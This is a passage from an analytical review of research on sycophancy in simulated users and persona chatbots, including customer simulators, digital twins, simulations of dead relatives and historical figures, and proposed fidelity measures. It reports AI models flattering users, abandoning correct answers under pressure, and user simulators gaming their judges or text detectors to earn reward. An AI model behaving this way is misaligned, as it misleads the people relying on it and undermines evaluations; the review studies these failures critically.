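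## Simulated users compared with records of real ones

Records of real conversations are more systematic evidence than a friend's chance remark. Companies that build AI assistants often test them on simulated customers, and researchers can compare those simulations with what real customers wrote.

In these tests the simulation plays the user, and it may try to please whoever is helping it, usually another AI such as an airline's booking assistant. A simulated passenger who forgives all the assistant's mistakes has much the same fault as a simulated finance director who forgives the analyst's. But preference tuning rewards a model for pleasing the people it assists, and here the model is the one being assisted. The results therefore show whether the model still tends to please others when its role changes, but they don't measure how strongly a simulation would flatter a human user. Also, most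 of the simulated users are customers with an assigned task, not copies of particular people.

### Customers who cooperate too much

In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a language model plays a passenger or shopper with a request, such as changing a flight. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares conversations from 31 simulators with conversations from 451 people who played the customers in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent.

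Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores out of 100. Four of them cover behaviour: style, how much information customers give at once, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react when something goes wrong. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds with real and simulated customers, and the sixth compares the ratings they give it. Each behaviour, such as the share of messages that are polite, receives a score of

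$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

where $M$ is the simulator's rate and $H$ is the human rate. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. A simulator that was polite in only 4.8% of messages would also score 48, so the index measures the distance from people but not its direction.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. GPT-4o switched to another approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people, for instance by politely offering an email address when a real customer might complain. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Some of that gain came from simulated customers volunteering all their details at once, which is helpful but isn't flattery.

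GPT-5.1 also rated the conversations more favorably than people did. It scored the agent 1.11 points higher for seeming human and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again, on scales with three to five options. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

These findings concern general cooperativeness, and the measures are rough. Software counted words and phrases across all messages, not only those that followed a mistake by the agent. A more realistic prompt, meant to correct the behaviour, made some habits more human but lowered GPT-5-mini's index from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks.

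### Customers who never leave

Unlike people who play a customer with an assigned goal, the customers in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) could decide that they didn't want the product. Its data are 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. The parent paid in 793 of them.

Chen stopped 374 of these conversations at up to three points each and had a model write the parent's next message. A second model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-point scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4).

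| Customers and stage | Real messages | Simulated messages |
|---|---|---|
| Non-buyers, resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Non-buyers, considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Non-buyers, deciding to buy | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Buyers, resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Buyers, considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

The simulated parents stayed interested when real parents were leaving, though they didn't make purchases that the real parents hadn't made. Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked "How much?" The difference was largest after a sales pitch, when 75.2% of the simulated messages showed the parent considering the offer, compared with 45.3% of the real ones. A salesperson who practised on these simulations would come to think that pitching works much better than it does.

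On average, simulated messages were 0.40 steps too keen for people who never paid and 0.09 steps too keen for those who did. Chen concludes that simulators fail specifically with people who are going to leave. However, even a perfect simulator would produce some of this contrast. For example, suppose that at one point in a conversation, half of customers write "busy" and leave, while the other half ask the price and later pay. A perfect simulator has only the conversation so far, so it should write "busy" half the time. Its messages would then be too keen, on average, for the people who left and too reluctant for those who paid.

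This changes how to read the remedy Chen tested, telling the model that it could be uninterested, impatient or curt. Weighted by the real shares of buyers and non-buyers, the average error fell from about 0.31 steps to about 0.02. The error became +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other, but a perfect simulator would show the same pattern. The instruction may have corrected the excess interest quite well on average, although the data can't show whether the simulation lost interest at the right moments.

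The study covers one service in one culture, and language models assigned all the stages. In Chen's tests, the result held when a model from a different company wrote the messages, and also when one assigned the stages.

### What makes a user object

A simulation can object as often as the real person but to the wrong things. Suppose an analyst brings the finance director ten plans, five of them expensive. He rejects four of the expensive plans and none of the cheap ones, while his simulation rejects two of each. Both reject four plans in ten, so the simulation has level fidelity: it matches how often he objects. It lacks effect fidelity, because a high cost raises his rejection rate by 80 percentage points and doesn't change the simulation's. An analyst who practised on it would not learn that she should cut costs.

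*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested both kinds of fidelity with WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Huang selected conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Simulators received each conversation through that reply and wrote the user's next message. A judge model then decided whether each real or simulated message pushed back, by disputing what the assistant had said or insisting on the user's position.

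The stance gap $D$ compares how much a challenge raises pushback in simulated and real users:

$$D = \big[P_{\text{sim}}(\text{challenge}) - P_{\text{sim}}(\text{endorse})\big] - \big[P_{\text{real}}(\text{challenge}) - P_{\text{real}}(\text{endorse})\big]$$

Each $P$ is the share of messages that push back after that kind of reply. A $D$ of zero means the simulator reacts to a challenge as strongly as people do. A simulator that pushes back 10 percentage points too often after every kind of reply also has a $D$ of zero, because the excess cancels out.

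| User | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −0.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +0.08 |

The row for real users comes from the 1,777 conversations in the main comparison with Luna. Huang ran the Claude models on only 200 conversations and calculated each $D$ from the real replies to the same conversations.

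Luna objected just as often when the assistant agreed with it as when the assistant disagreed. Its objections depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant agreed with it, Luna objected 16% of the time if a judge model considered the shared position correct and 58% if not. Real users objected 7% and 12% of the time. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

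Luna's problem is therefore that it loses track of the position it is meant to represent, not that it flatters. It still corrects false claims, so a test that measured only whether it accepts them would make it look admirably independent. In the role of the finance director, it might correct the analyst's figures but fail to maintain the director's view of Lisbon.

Sonnet and Opus reacted to a challenge about as strongly as people did, or slightly more, so this isn't a general limit of language models. However, they objected far too often overall. Luna's result depends on how one counts replies such as "I meant ...", which it wrote after 21.2% of challenges. Treating about half of them as disguised insistence moves $D$ to between −0.08 and −0.05, and counting all of them as pushback makes it +0.03. The gap was also negative with one of two other judge models, and almost zero with the other.

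Huang tried two corrections. The first gave Luna examples of real users' replies from similar situations, which brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs but didn't make it respond to the assistant's stance. The second told Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. This raised the effect of a challenge to 12 points, compared with 10 for real users in the same conversations. Most of the improvement came from Luna attacking its own position less often. It still disputed challenges that the judge considered wrong about as often as before, so the instruction to react to the assistant's stance may explain the gain better than the limit on knowledge.

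Four of these five simulators pushed back more than real users did, which seems to contradict the overly cooperative customers in τ-bench. The newer models and different conversations may explain some of the difference, but simulated users may also respond too much to what the assistant says, which can produce both too many thanks and too many objections. Luna acknowledged the assistant's reply after 26.0% of endorsements, while real users did so after 5.5% and often just went on to what they wanted next.

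### Twins of particular users

Huang cites an earlier study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which real people and their simulations reacted similarly to an assistant. Of the studies here, it comes closest to the question of drift toward flattery, because its simulations copied particular people. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four AI models about their values, a controversial subject, their emotional wellbeing and anything else they liked. GPT-4o then played each person, using their demographic details and what they had written about their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. Each simulation held its own conversations with the same four models.

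A judge model scored the user's side from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, which here meant excessive praise of the assistant, unwarranted agreement and seeking its approval. People averaged 1.18, with 90% of their scores at 1, while their twins averaged 3.41. The twins also tried harder to build a relationship with the assistant, scoring 4.43 on that measure compared with 2.22 for people.

The gap grew during the conversation. The twins' sycophancy jumped after the assistant's first reply and kept rising, while people's rose only gently. The twins therefore drifted toward flattery more than the people they simulated, although they were flattering an AI. However, the twins and the people chose different topics, so they weren't always reacting to the same replies.

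The similarity Huang cites is in how users responded to flattery. When an assistant's message was more sycophantic, the user's next message tended to be slightly more sycophantic too, with a slope of 0.057 for both people and twins. On this measure, the twins had effect fidelity without level fidelity, because they responded to flattery as people did but were already flattering the assistant much more.

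The assistant, however, responded differently to twins than to people. When people became more sycophantic, the assistant's next reply tended to become more sycophantic too (a slope of 0.151), but when twins did, its next reply tended to become less so (−0.084). A developer who tested an assistant only on twins like these could miss how it and a human user reinforce each other's sycophancy. These slopes are statistical associations, not results of an experiment that varied the flattery.

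The twins also predicted individual preferences poorly. After their conversations, they picked the person's favourite of the four models 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings agreed with their rankings 68.8% of the time. GPT-4o is now an old model and the profiles were short, so a current twin with a more detailed profile might do better.

### Training on what people really wrote

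Kirk and colleagues also tuned a small assistant on people's ratings, which made it about half a point more sycophantic on the same ten-point scale, as the theory of approval rewards predicts. Developers of simulated users can instead train them to match messages that real people wrote.

Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, compared simulated messages with real ones from five volunteers, each of whom had written about 1,000 messages to role-playing characters. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on each volunteer's messages. A judge model then had to pick the volunteer's real next message from a pair in which the other message was simulated. It picked the simulated message 18% of the time when the simulation used only a prompt, 24% when the prompt included a profile of the person, and 56% after fine-tuning. Guessing at random would give 50%. The prompted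 simulations ran on a different model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so training may not account for the whole difference.

The simulations were also trained on the points at which volunteers ended a conversation, so unlike Chen's customers, they can leave. But the comparison covers only written replies and doesn't show whether the simulations leave when the person would. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how obliging the simulations were. The volunteers had chosen their own characters and rated the replies 4.2 out of 5 on average, so their messages may contain few examples of how they behave when displeased.

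Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, a different team from the one that tested whether twins can replace survey respondents, turned the judge's difficulty into a reward. During training, a judge model reads a person's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one generated. It gives a score $s$ from 1 (the real reply is clearly the person's) to 7 (the generated one is), and the simulator receives

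$$r = \frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}$$

A score of 4 means the judge can't decide, and it earns 0.5. Any score of 5 or more earns 0.67, so the simulator gains nothing extra by seeming much more human than the real person. Wang and colleagues added this cap because early versions had learned to exploit the judge that way.

Human judges, who didn't know the people involved, picked the resulting simulation over the real person 57% of the time in chat and 50% on Reddit. Before this stage of training, the figures were 49% and 41%. Larger models not trained for this task, including GPT-5, tended to write long, hedged replies that read like an assistant's.

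Rewarding a simulation for fooling the judge could make it less obliging, because excessive thanks can reveal that a reply came from a machine. Under the covariance rule for tuning, agreement would fall if agreeing replies fooled the judge less often than other replies did. But messages again give far more evidence of a person's style than of their stubbornness. One version of the simulator wrote chat replies that were hard to identify as a machine's, yet they scored only 4.7 out of 100 for matching the content of what people had written.

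A simulator can also score well with its judge in ways unrelated to the person. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), simulators trained against a fixed detector of artificial text earned the maximum reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages in shorter conversations. The proposed remedy is to retrain the detector regularly. *TRACER* (2026) describes a simulator trained for customer-service conversations that came closer to real customers in its typing errors and in how gradually it revealed information, but these too are matters of style and pace.

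*MIMESIS* (2026) provides the closest evidence on how obliging simulators are. It trained them on 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, including difficult ones. This made them more like real users, with the largest improvement on an index for τ-bench. When the instructions specified no difficult behaviour, the simulators remained cooperative, scoring 0.98 to 0.99. They had learned to be difficult when instructed, so the training would help a simulated director only if his prompt said when he is difficult.

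None of these studies measured how much more often the simulation agreed than the real person did, before and after the change of reward, so it is unknown whether the new rewards reduce excess agreement. A better score for realism can't settle this. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave simulated users ten kinds of fault, for example by telling them to approve broken work or to favour one agent, and checked whether four existing sets of measures scored these users lower. Three of the sets detected five or six of the faults, and the one adapted from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none. All four missed the favouritism, and some combined scores were higher for users who approved broken work.

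## Studies of simulated people in everyday use

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the persona prompt and kept every reply. Ordinary users can reword what a simulation has said, ask for another answer, rewrite its profile or switch to a version they like better. Any of these can make a simulation more flattering, even if nobody retrains the model on user feedback.

### Editing, regenerating and switching

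On Character.AI, users publish short descriptions of characters and chat with their own characters or other people's. Some come from fiction and others copy real people. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,374 posts from the service's Reddit forum, from October 2022 to March 2025. Three researchers developed categories from a sample of 400 posts, and GPT-4o-mini then labelled the full set.

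One user advised editing a reply a little "towards the response you want", because later replies would then come closer to it. (The researchers reworded all quotations to protect users' privacy.) This works because a chat model receives the conversation as text, usually with no sign of which lines the user has edited. Suppose the simulated finance director writes, "No. We can't afford Lisbon," and the analyst changes this to "Maybe, if the lease is cheap." The model then writes the director's next reply as if he had said that.

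Users also swipe for new answers until they get one they like. Suppose the simulated director approves the Lisbon office in one reply out of ten, and the analyst stops at the first approval. She has a 41% chance of getting one within five replies and 65% within ten. The real director would remember his earlier refusals, but each swipe generates a reply without them. This is best-of-$N$ selection done by hand, with her own wishes in place of the reward model. A test that used only first replies might find no excess agreement, even though the conversation she keeps would end with his approval.

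Another user reported telling a character mid-conversation to stop doing something, then deleting the instruction so that the story read smoothly. Anyone reading the transcript later would see the character change for no visible reason and could mistake the change for drift. Researchers who study drift in saved conversations therefore need a log of edits and deletions as well as the final text.

The profile gives users still more control. One user filled the 500-character limit with a description of a character's personality and abilities, and others supplied sample dialogue. A daughter describing her father within that limit would have to leave out most of what she knows about him, and she may well leave out his temper.

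However, many of these users were trying to keep their characters accurate. One complained that a character openly said it found the user attractive, when the original would have shown this differently or not at all. Another wrote a summary every four messages, partly to remind a character that it wasn't supposed to be nice at that point. A third closed a chat when a character claimed powers that the original doesn't have. GPT-4o-mini also labelled 1,254 posts as concerning violent or abusive scenarios, which are unlikely to be requests for kindness. Users can apply the same tools to make a character flatter them or to correct its flattery.

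The posts can't show which use is more common. Ma and colleagues counted 1,619 posts about keeping a character in line with the user's expectations, but did not separate edits that made it kinder from edits that made it more accurate. They also collected the forum's top-ranking posts, so their sample over-represents posts that other readers enjoyed. Character.AI's records could settle the question by showing each reply before and after an edit. For a simulation of a real person, someone who knew that person could then judge which version was more like them.

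### What users reward in assistants

Experiments on ordinary assistants give a better idea of which replies users would keep. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it.

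After the endorsing conversations, people felt more strongly that they had been in the right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the three experiments, they rated endorsing replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they also rated their likelihood of returning to the model 13% higher.

In one of the experiments, 801 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply labeled as coming from either another person or an AI, though an AI had written all the replies. Endorsement changed people's judgments about equally under both labels, but they trusted the replies more when they believed a person had written them. A simulation of a real person is an AI with a person's name on it, so its flattery should influence users at least as much as an assistant's. This is an inference, because no reply was attributed to anyone the participants knew.

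The other experiment compared a warm, informal style with a neutral, machine-like one. Style made no significant difference to how much endorsement changed people's judgments. If this carries over to simulated people, a simulated director who grumbles while he approves the Lisbon office would mislead the analyst as much as a charming one. She might not notice, since participants rated the endorsing and the disapproving models as equally objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*.

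In this research, people rated one kind of assistant without trying the other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* tested which kind people choose when they can try several. In one of its studies, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, all unlabelled, and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Just over half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging assistant were more likely to praise its objectivity.

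A separate study in the same paper followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to the sycophantic assistant felt increasingly understood by it, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations and its instructions stayed the same. So if a mourner finds a simulated parent more convincing each month, that is not good evidence that the simulation has become more accurate.

More flattery doesn't always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with three different sets of instructions and with none added. They measured how often each version validated users who described personal situations, and how often it still answered factual questions correctly after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

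| Instructions | Validated the user | Correct after pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 50% | 82% |
| None | 78% | 60% |
| Be supportive, criticise gently | 94% | 45% |
| Agree, even at the cost of accuracy | 94% | 9% |

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of the four versions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the accuracy-first version scored 3.66 for respect and the most sycophantic one scored 4.47. The accuracy-first version also scored lower for satisfaction than every other version. But neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the model with no special instructions. In a second experiment, 198 people used the four versions to improve emails they had written, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably.

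The three papers' results are consistent if people dislike an assistant that agrees less than they are used to. Cheng and colleagues had set their sycophantic model to endorse users about as often as leading commercial models do. In the choice experiment, making the neutral assistant took a second step to remove the validating language that an ordinary model adds. In each case, the less popular version was less agreeable than an ordinary assistant, and Naveed and Fain found no reward for making an assistant more agreeable than that. If simulations follow the same pattern, users' choices would move a harsh character toward the ordinary assistant's level of agreement, but might have little effect on a character who is already that agreeable.

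It is uncertain whether users prefer simulations that agree with them. Naveed and Fain couldn't separate the effect of the accuracy-first version's disagreement from the effect of its tone, so people may have objected to the tone. Someone who opens a simulation of a famously severe editor may also want severity, as some of the Character.AI users did. A fair test would offer people several versions of someone they know, including one that agrees as often as the real person does, and record which version they prefer and which they think is most accurate.

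### Simulations of the dead

People who simulate a dead relative usually knew the original well, so they are well placed to notice false kindness, but they also have a strong reason to welcome it. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had each used such a simulation for at least a month, most of them to talk to a parent or grandparent. Seventeen had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, rather than relying only on a service built for mourning or role-play.

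Users were selective in what they told the model. One woman gave it warm memories of her grandmother, along with regrets and illnesses, but left out anything that might shame the family. During conversations, users also corrected replies that sounded wrong. A 40-year-old woman told her simulated father, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Li and Lan don't say whether the simulation had been too gentle or too cold.

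The same woman said that she was gradually forgetting her father's stubborn and stern side, because she didn't want him to become like that. She was stricter about whether the simulation spoke like him than about whether it had his character. Because she corrects the simulation from memory, a father who never scolds her will seem more and more accurate as her memory of him softens.

Other users explained away the simulation's mistakes. One man attributed his simulated uncle's forgetfulness to the uncle's age. A user who reasons this way could also excuse flattery, by deciding that a harsh person had mellowed.

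Li and Lan conclude that emotionally resonant stories generated by the simulation gradually become more prominent than factual memories. In their clearest example, a woman showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph. The reply described a windy day when the granddaughter had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman couldn't remember this and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the software had made it up. The story portrays her as a loving granddaughter, so if it is false, it flatters her in a way that counting how often the simulation agrees with her would not detect.

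The example shows doubt about a memory, but not a false memory replacing a true one. Li and Lan did not test what people remembered before and after using a simulation, so the gradual change they describe is based on users' own accounts. They also recruited through social media, and people who found the experience comforting may have been more willing to talk about it.

In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) observed 16 people using simulations of a relative or friend who had died. Each participant described the dead person's personality and way of speaking, then chatted for about 20 minutes with a version that spoke as that person and for about 20 minutes with one that spoke about them in the third person. A researcher passed the messages to GPT-4 and lightly edited its replies, which took 60 to 90 seconds each.

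Most participants found the first-person version more vivid, and several found it comforting. One said it gave her the closure she had badly needed. Participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether its facts were correct. For example, one man's simulated stepfather got the facts right but used a single greeting that the real one would never have used. The man stopped believing in the simulation and said he couldn't get back into it.

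None of the people quoted in either paper said outright that a simulation was kinder than the person had been. The closest complaints were about affection. Manning and colleagues mention terms such as "champ" and "sweetie" that the dead person would not have used. One woman noticed Spanish endearments that her grandmother never said, but took them "with a grain of salt". So unfamiliar affection ended the illusion for some people, while others overlooked it.

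One participant's grandmother had talked at people and never had a real conversation with them. The participant found the third-person version more accurate than the first-person one because its long descriptions happened to resemble her grandmother's monologues. The first-person version responded attentively, which her grandmother never did. The third-person version gave the participant a sense of recognition more than comfort.

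We can't tell from the interviews how often simulations of the dead are too kind. Neither team had a record of how the dead person would have answered, and neither reports asking people directly whether the simulation was kinder than the person had been. Users who didn't mention excess kindness may not have encountered it, may not have noticed it or may have liked it too much to complain. Manning and colleagues also held only one session with each person, too short to show drift. Researchers could learn more by showing relatives unlabelled replies, some from the person's real letters and messages and some generated, and asking which were too gentle.

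### When comfort is the aim

A mourner may reasonably reply that none of this matters. One woman in Li and Lan's study felt guilty because she had once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to the simulation, she felt as if her grandmother was forgiving her. "I know it is not real, but it made me feel so better," she said. Her grandmother might well have forgiven her, and if not, a refusal would probably not have helped her granddaughter. A Character.AI user pointed out that people have always spoken at gravesides and imagined the answers. People don't usually object to those imagined answers, though they are probably kinder than the real ones would have been.

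Li and Lan take a similar view. They say they aren't concerned with whether a simulation perfectly replicates the dead, and that talking to one, within reasonable limits, can be a legitimate way to maintain a bond with the person who died. Excess agreement needn't be a defect for someone who wants comfort and knows what they are getting.

The defence is weaker when the user asks for advice. In Manning and colleagues' study, a man told his simulated grandfather, "I don't know if I'm on the right path," and asked what his grandfather would say if he were there. If the man acts on the answer because he trusts his grandfather's judgment, he needs that judgment and not a kinder substitute. People can move from seeking comfort to seeking advice within a single conversation, without any change in the software.

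Manning and colleagues note that a simulation that comforts one relative might seem to another to violate the dead person's dignity. For example, a brother who suffered most from his father's temper could object to a gentle version that his sister treats as the real man. A simulation may also harm the user's own memories. On the Character.AI forum, someone warned a man who had simulated his late girlfriend that the bot's slightly different personality could overshadow his memory of her, so that he might "lose her twice".

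### Historical figures who apologise

Simulations of historical figures can be compared with the public record. The best-known case is Historical Figures Chat, an app by the software engineer Sidhant Chadda that offered conversations with more than 20,000 notable people. In January 2023, a user posted a conversation in which a simulated Heinrich Himmler, one of the chief organisers of the Holocaust, expressed regret for everything he had done. The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* reported this and similar conversations, and quoted a critic who said that the app's Henry Ford would not be honest about his antisemitism. *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History*, a press report carried by the history site Bunk, described simulated dictators and Nazis who falsely apologised for their crimes.

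The app's figures did not always apologise. The Jerusalem Post reported that the simulated Himmler and Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, both denied involvement in the Holocaust. Denial is also false, but it is a different kind of error from remorse, since a guilty man may well lie about his crimes. Journalists and users tried only one app and did not count how often each answer appeared, and their trials give little evidence of how current models would play the same men.

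An apology from the simulated Himmler could be flattery, since a decent user would want to hear it, but it could also come from the app's safeguards against hate speech, which Mezha.Media reported. Such safeguards can soften a character regardless of what the user wants to hear. Sometimes their effect is visible in a reply. For *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), researchers had ChatGPT speak as the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. In one reply, it refused to disparage gay people, citing its duty "as a language AI model", then quoted Gandhi in the third person. Because ChatGPT was following a safety rule and had dropped the role, the reply is not evidence of whether the character would have sided with its user.

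Models without modern training text or safeguards don't soften the past in this way. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small language models trained from scratch on Polish text printed before 1918. One model, prompted with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", produced the antisemitic stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger model, given a neutral opening in the style of a news report, wrote a birth notice. These are single samples from models that don't simulate anyone in particular, but they show that prejudice in the source text can survive when nobody has trained or filtered it out.

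Researchers could distinguish flattery from the effects of a safety filter by varying the user's opinion, as in the Lisbon example. If a simulated Himmler apologised to a user who condemned him and boasted to one who professed to admire him, he would be taking the user's side. But a filter might block the boast and so hide the flattery. A simulated Henry Ford judging a user's car design would avoid this problem, because a hate-speech filter should not block criticism of a car. Researchers could ask for his judgement once when the user is proud of the design and once when the user thinks it is poor.

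## How faithfulness to a real person could be measured

To find out whether a simulation flatters its user, researchers would need to have the same user express the same opinion to both the simulation and the person it simulates. Other studies have used most parts of the test proposed here, but none has combined them.

### Level, following and drift

Suppose the finance director and his simulation each judge a long list of plans, including the Lisbon office. For a random half of the plans, the user says she is in favour, and for the rest she says she is against. Let $O_f$ be the share the original endorses of the plans she says she favours, and $O_a$ the share he endorses of the plans she says she opposes. Let $S_f$ and $S_a$ be the same shares for the simulation.

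The level gap is how much more the simulation endorses overall:

$$L = \frac{S_f + S_a}{2} - \frac{O_f + O_a}{2}$$

The following gap is how much more the simulation's answer moves with the user's view:

$$F = (S_f - S_a) - (O_f - O_a)$$

Drift is a change in either gap during a conversation, over rounds of user feedback, or from one model version to the next.

| Who judges the plans | User in favour | User against | Average | Difference |
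|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 30% | 25% | 27.5% | 5 points |
| Simulation | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40 points |
| Gap | | | 12.5 points (level) | 35 points (following) |

A test that used only supporters of each plan could not separate the level gap from the following gap. When the user favours a plan, the simulation's endorsement rate is 30 points higher than the director's, which is the level gap plus half the following gap. Another simulation might endorse 60% of the plans the user favours and 55% of those the user opposes. It would show the same 30-point difference with supporters, but its level gap would be 30 points and its following gap zero. It would endorse too many plans regardless of the user's view, but respond to that view no more than the director does.

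The simulation's excess agreement with the user, averaged over both conditions, is half the "following gap". Agreeing with a user who opposes a plan means rejecting it, so the director agrees with her on 30% of the plans she favours and 75% of those she opposes. The simulation agrees with her on 60% and 80%, an excess of 30 and 5 points, which averages 17.5. The level gap does not affect this average because a simulation that approves too many plans agrees more often with supporters and less often with opponents, by the same amount.

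The following gap has the same form as the stance gap that Huang used for simulated users, and it shares a weakness with other measures of changed answers. As Yao and colleagues point out, an answer changes only when the user's influence outweighs how firmly the model held it, so the rate of change depends on both. For example, if the original endorses 2% of plans when the user is against them and 4% when she is in favour, and the simulation endorses 33% and 50%, the following gap is 15 points (17 minus 2), yet the user's support roughly doubles the odds of approval for both. Researchers should report the change in odds as well, because the gap in points describes what users experience, while the change in odds is more informative about how strongly the user's view influences the answer.

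Measuring drift also requires the real person's later answers. By the twentieth message, the director might have softened to 40% and 30%, while the simulation has moved to 75% and 20%. Both now approve 7.5 points more on average, so the level gap is still 12.5, but the following gap has grown from 35 to 45. Counting the simulation's approvals would show only that it had become more lenient, as the director had.

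### The user's draft or a stranger's

A second test would check for praise of the user, which is different from endorsing the user's plan. The real person and the simulation would review the same draft, presented either as the user's own work or as a stranger's. SycophancyEval, a public test set that Naveed and Fain ran on assistants, already contains a version of this test. In its feedback questions, the user says that they like, dislike, wrote or did not write the same piece of work.

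Many people are gentler when the author is listening, so the comparison has to allow for the real person's tact. Suppose a severe editor gives a draft 4 out of 10 when told a stranger wrote it and 5 when told the user did, while her simulation gives it 4 and 8. The simulation adds 4 points for the user's authorship and she adds 1, so the simulation's excess is 3 points. A developer who tested it only on anonymous drafts would find nothing wrong, because it scores strangers' drafts as she does.

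A test should vary whether the user claims to have written a draft separately from the opinion they give of it. If a user says "I wrote this and it's terrible", no reply can both agree with them and praise the draft, so the answer shows whether the simulation tends to agree with users or praise their work.

Praise is harder to score than a verdict. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, took human comments telling people they were in the wrong and had a model rewrite them to engage more with the other person's perspective. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of the rewrites, but scores for social sycophancy, which count features such as validation and indirectness, rose substantially. With these measures, researchers could mistake a simulated director's polite refusal for flattery. They need separate scores for whether he approved and how warmly he responded.

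Participants also preferred the receptive versions of the human comments, by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. That is a good reason to make an assistant write receptively, but in a simulation of a curt man it is an error, however much users like it. Warmth must therefore also be judged against the real person's own replies.

Some existing measures separate these things. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a language model rated flattery and agreement on separate scales from 1 to 9. The main measure was the share of considerations in a conversation that supported the user's initial leaning. This share would help detect a simulated director who gives no verdict on Lisbon but lists five reasons to go and one to stay.

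### Giving both the same test

The real person has to give fresh answers, because his old ones went to other people, about other plans, and nobody varied what those people wanted to hear. He should read exactly the same message as the simulation and judge each plan before he learns what the simulation said about it. Since he would remember a plan, he can judge it only once, with a user who is either for or against it. The simulation can start afresh each time, so it can judge every plan once with a user who is for it and once with a user who is against it.

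He also has to believe the user means what she says. If he knows a coin toss decided her opinion, he will ignore it. One solution is to find a real supporter and a real opponent of each plan among the staff and toss a coin to decide which one brings it to him. Whoever is chosen would give the same summary and add one sentence of opinion. If he has worked with them for years, the simulation needs to be given what he knows about them, or the test should use people he has never met.

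Repeating the session with the director a few weeks later, with new plans of the same kind, gives an estimate of the closest match to expect from a simulation. This serves the same purpose as test-retest normalisation in the survey studies, but here researchers can simply treat the second session as if a simulation had produced it and calculate both gaps against the first. If the level gap between the director's two sessions is 6 points, a simulation with a gap of 5 is at least as close to his first session as his own second session was.

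The plans should be new to both the model and the director. If the company's archive contains his verdict on a similar office in Porto, the simulation may repeat it even if it can't predict his other opinions. Researchers should write the plans after the model's training has ended and check that neither the persona prompt nor the stored records contain the answers.

Long conversations are harder to match, because two conversations diverge after a few replies. For assistants, Bhattacharjee and colleagues address this by giving every model the same fixed context and the same test question. For a simulation, the fixed context could be a recorded conversation with the real person, which the simulation then continues. This makes the comparison fair, but the person's real lines may keep the simulation in character. Researchers would also need to test free conversations, asking questions at set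 points without adding them to the conversation.

### Controls and blinded acquaintances

Three extra versions of the simulation would help explain any gap. A version with no persona shows how far the default assistant goes along with the user. If the simulated director goes along with her just as far, his persona does not reduce that tendency. A version with only demographic facts shows whether the director's personal records make the simulation more faithful. A version with a colleague's profile shows whether the simulation resembles the director in particular or would match the head of marketing equally well.

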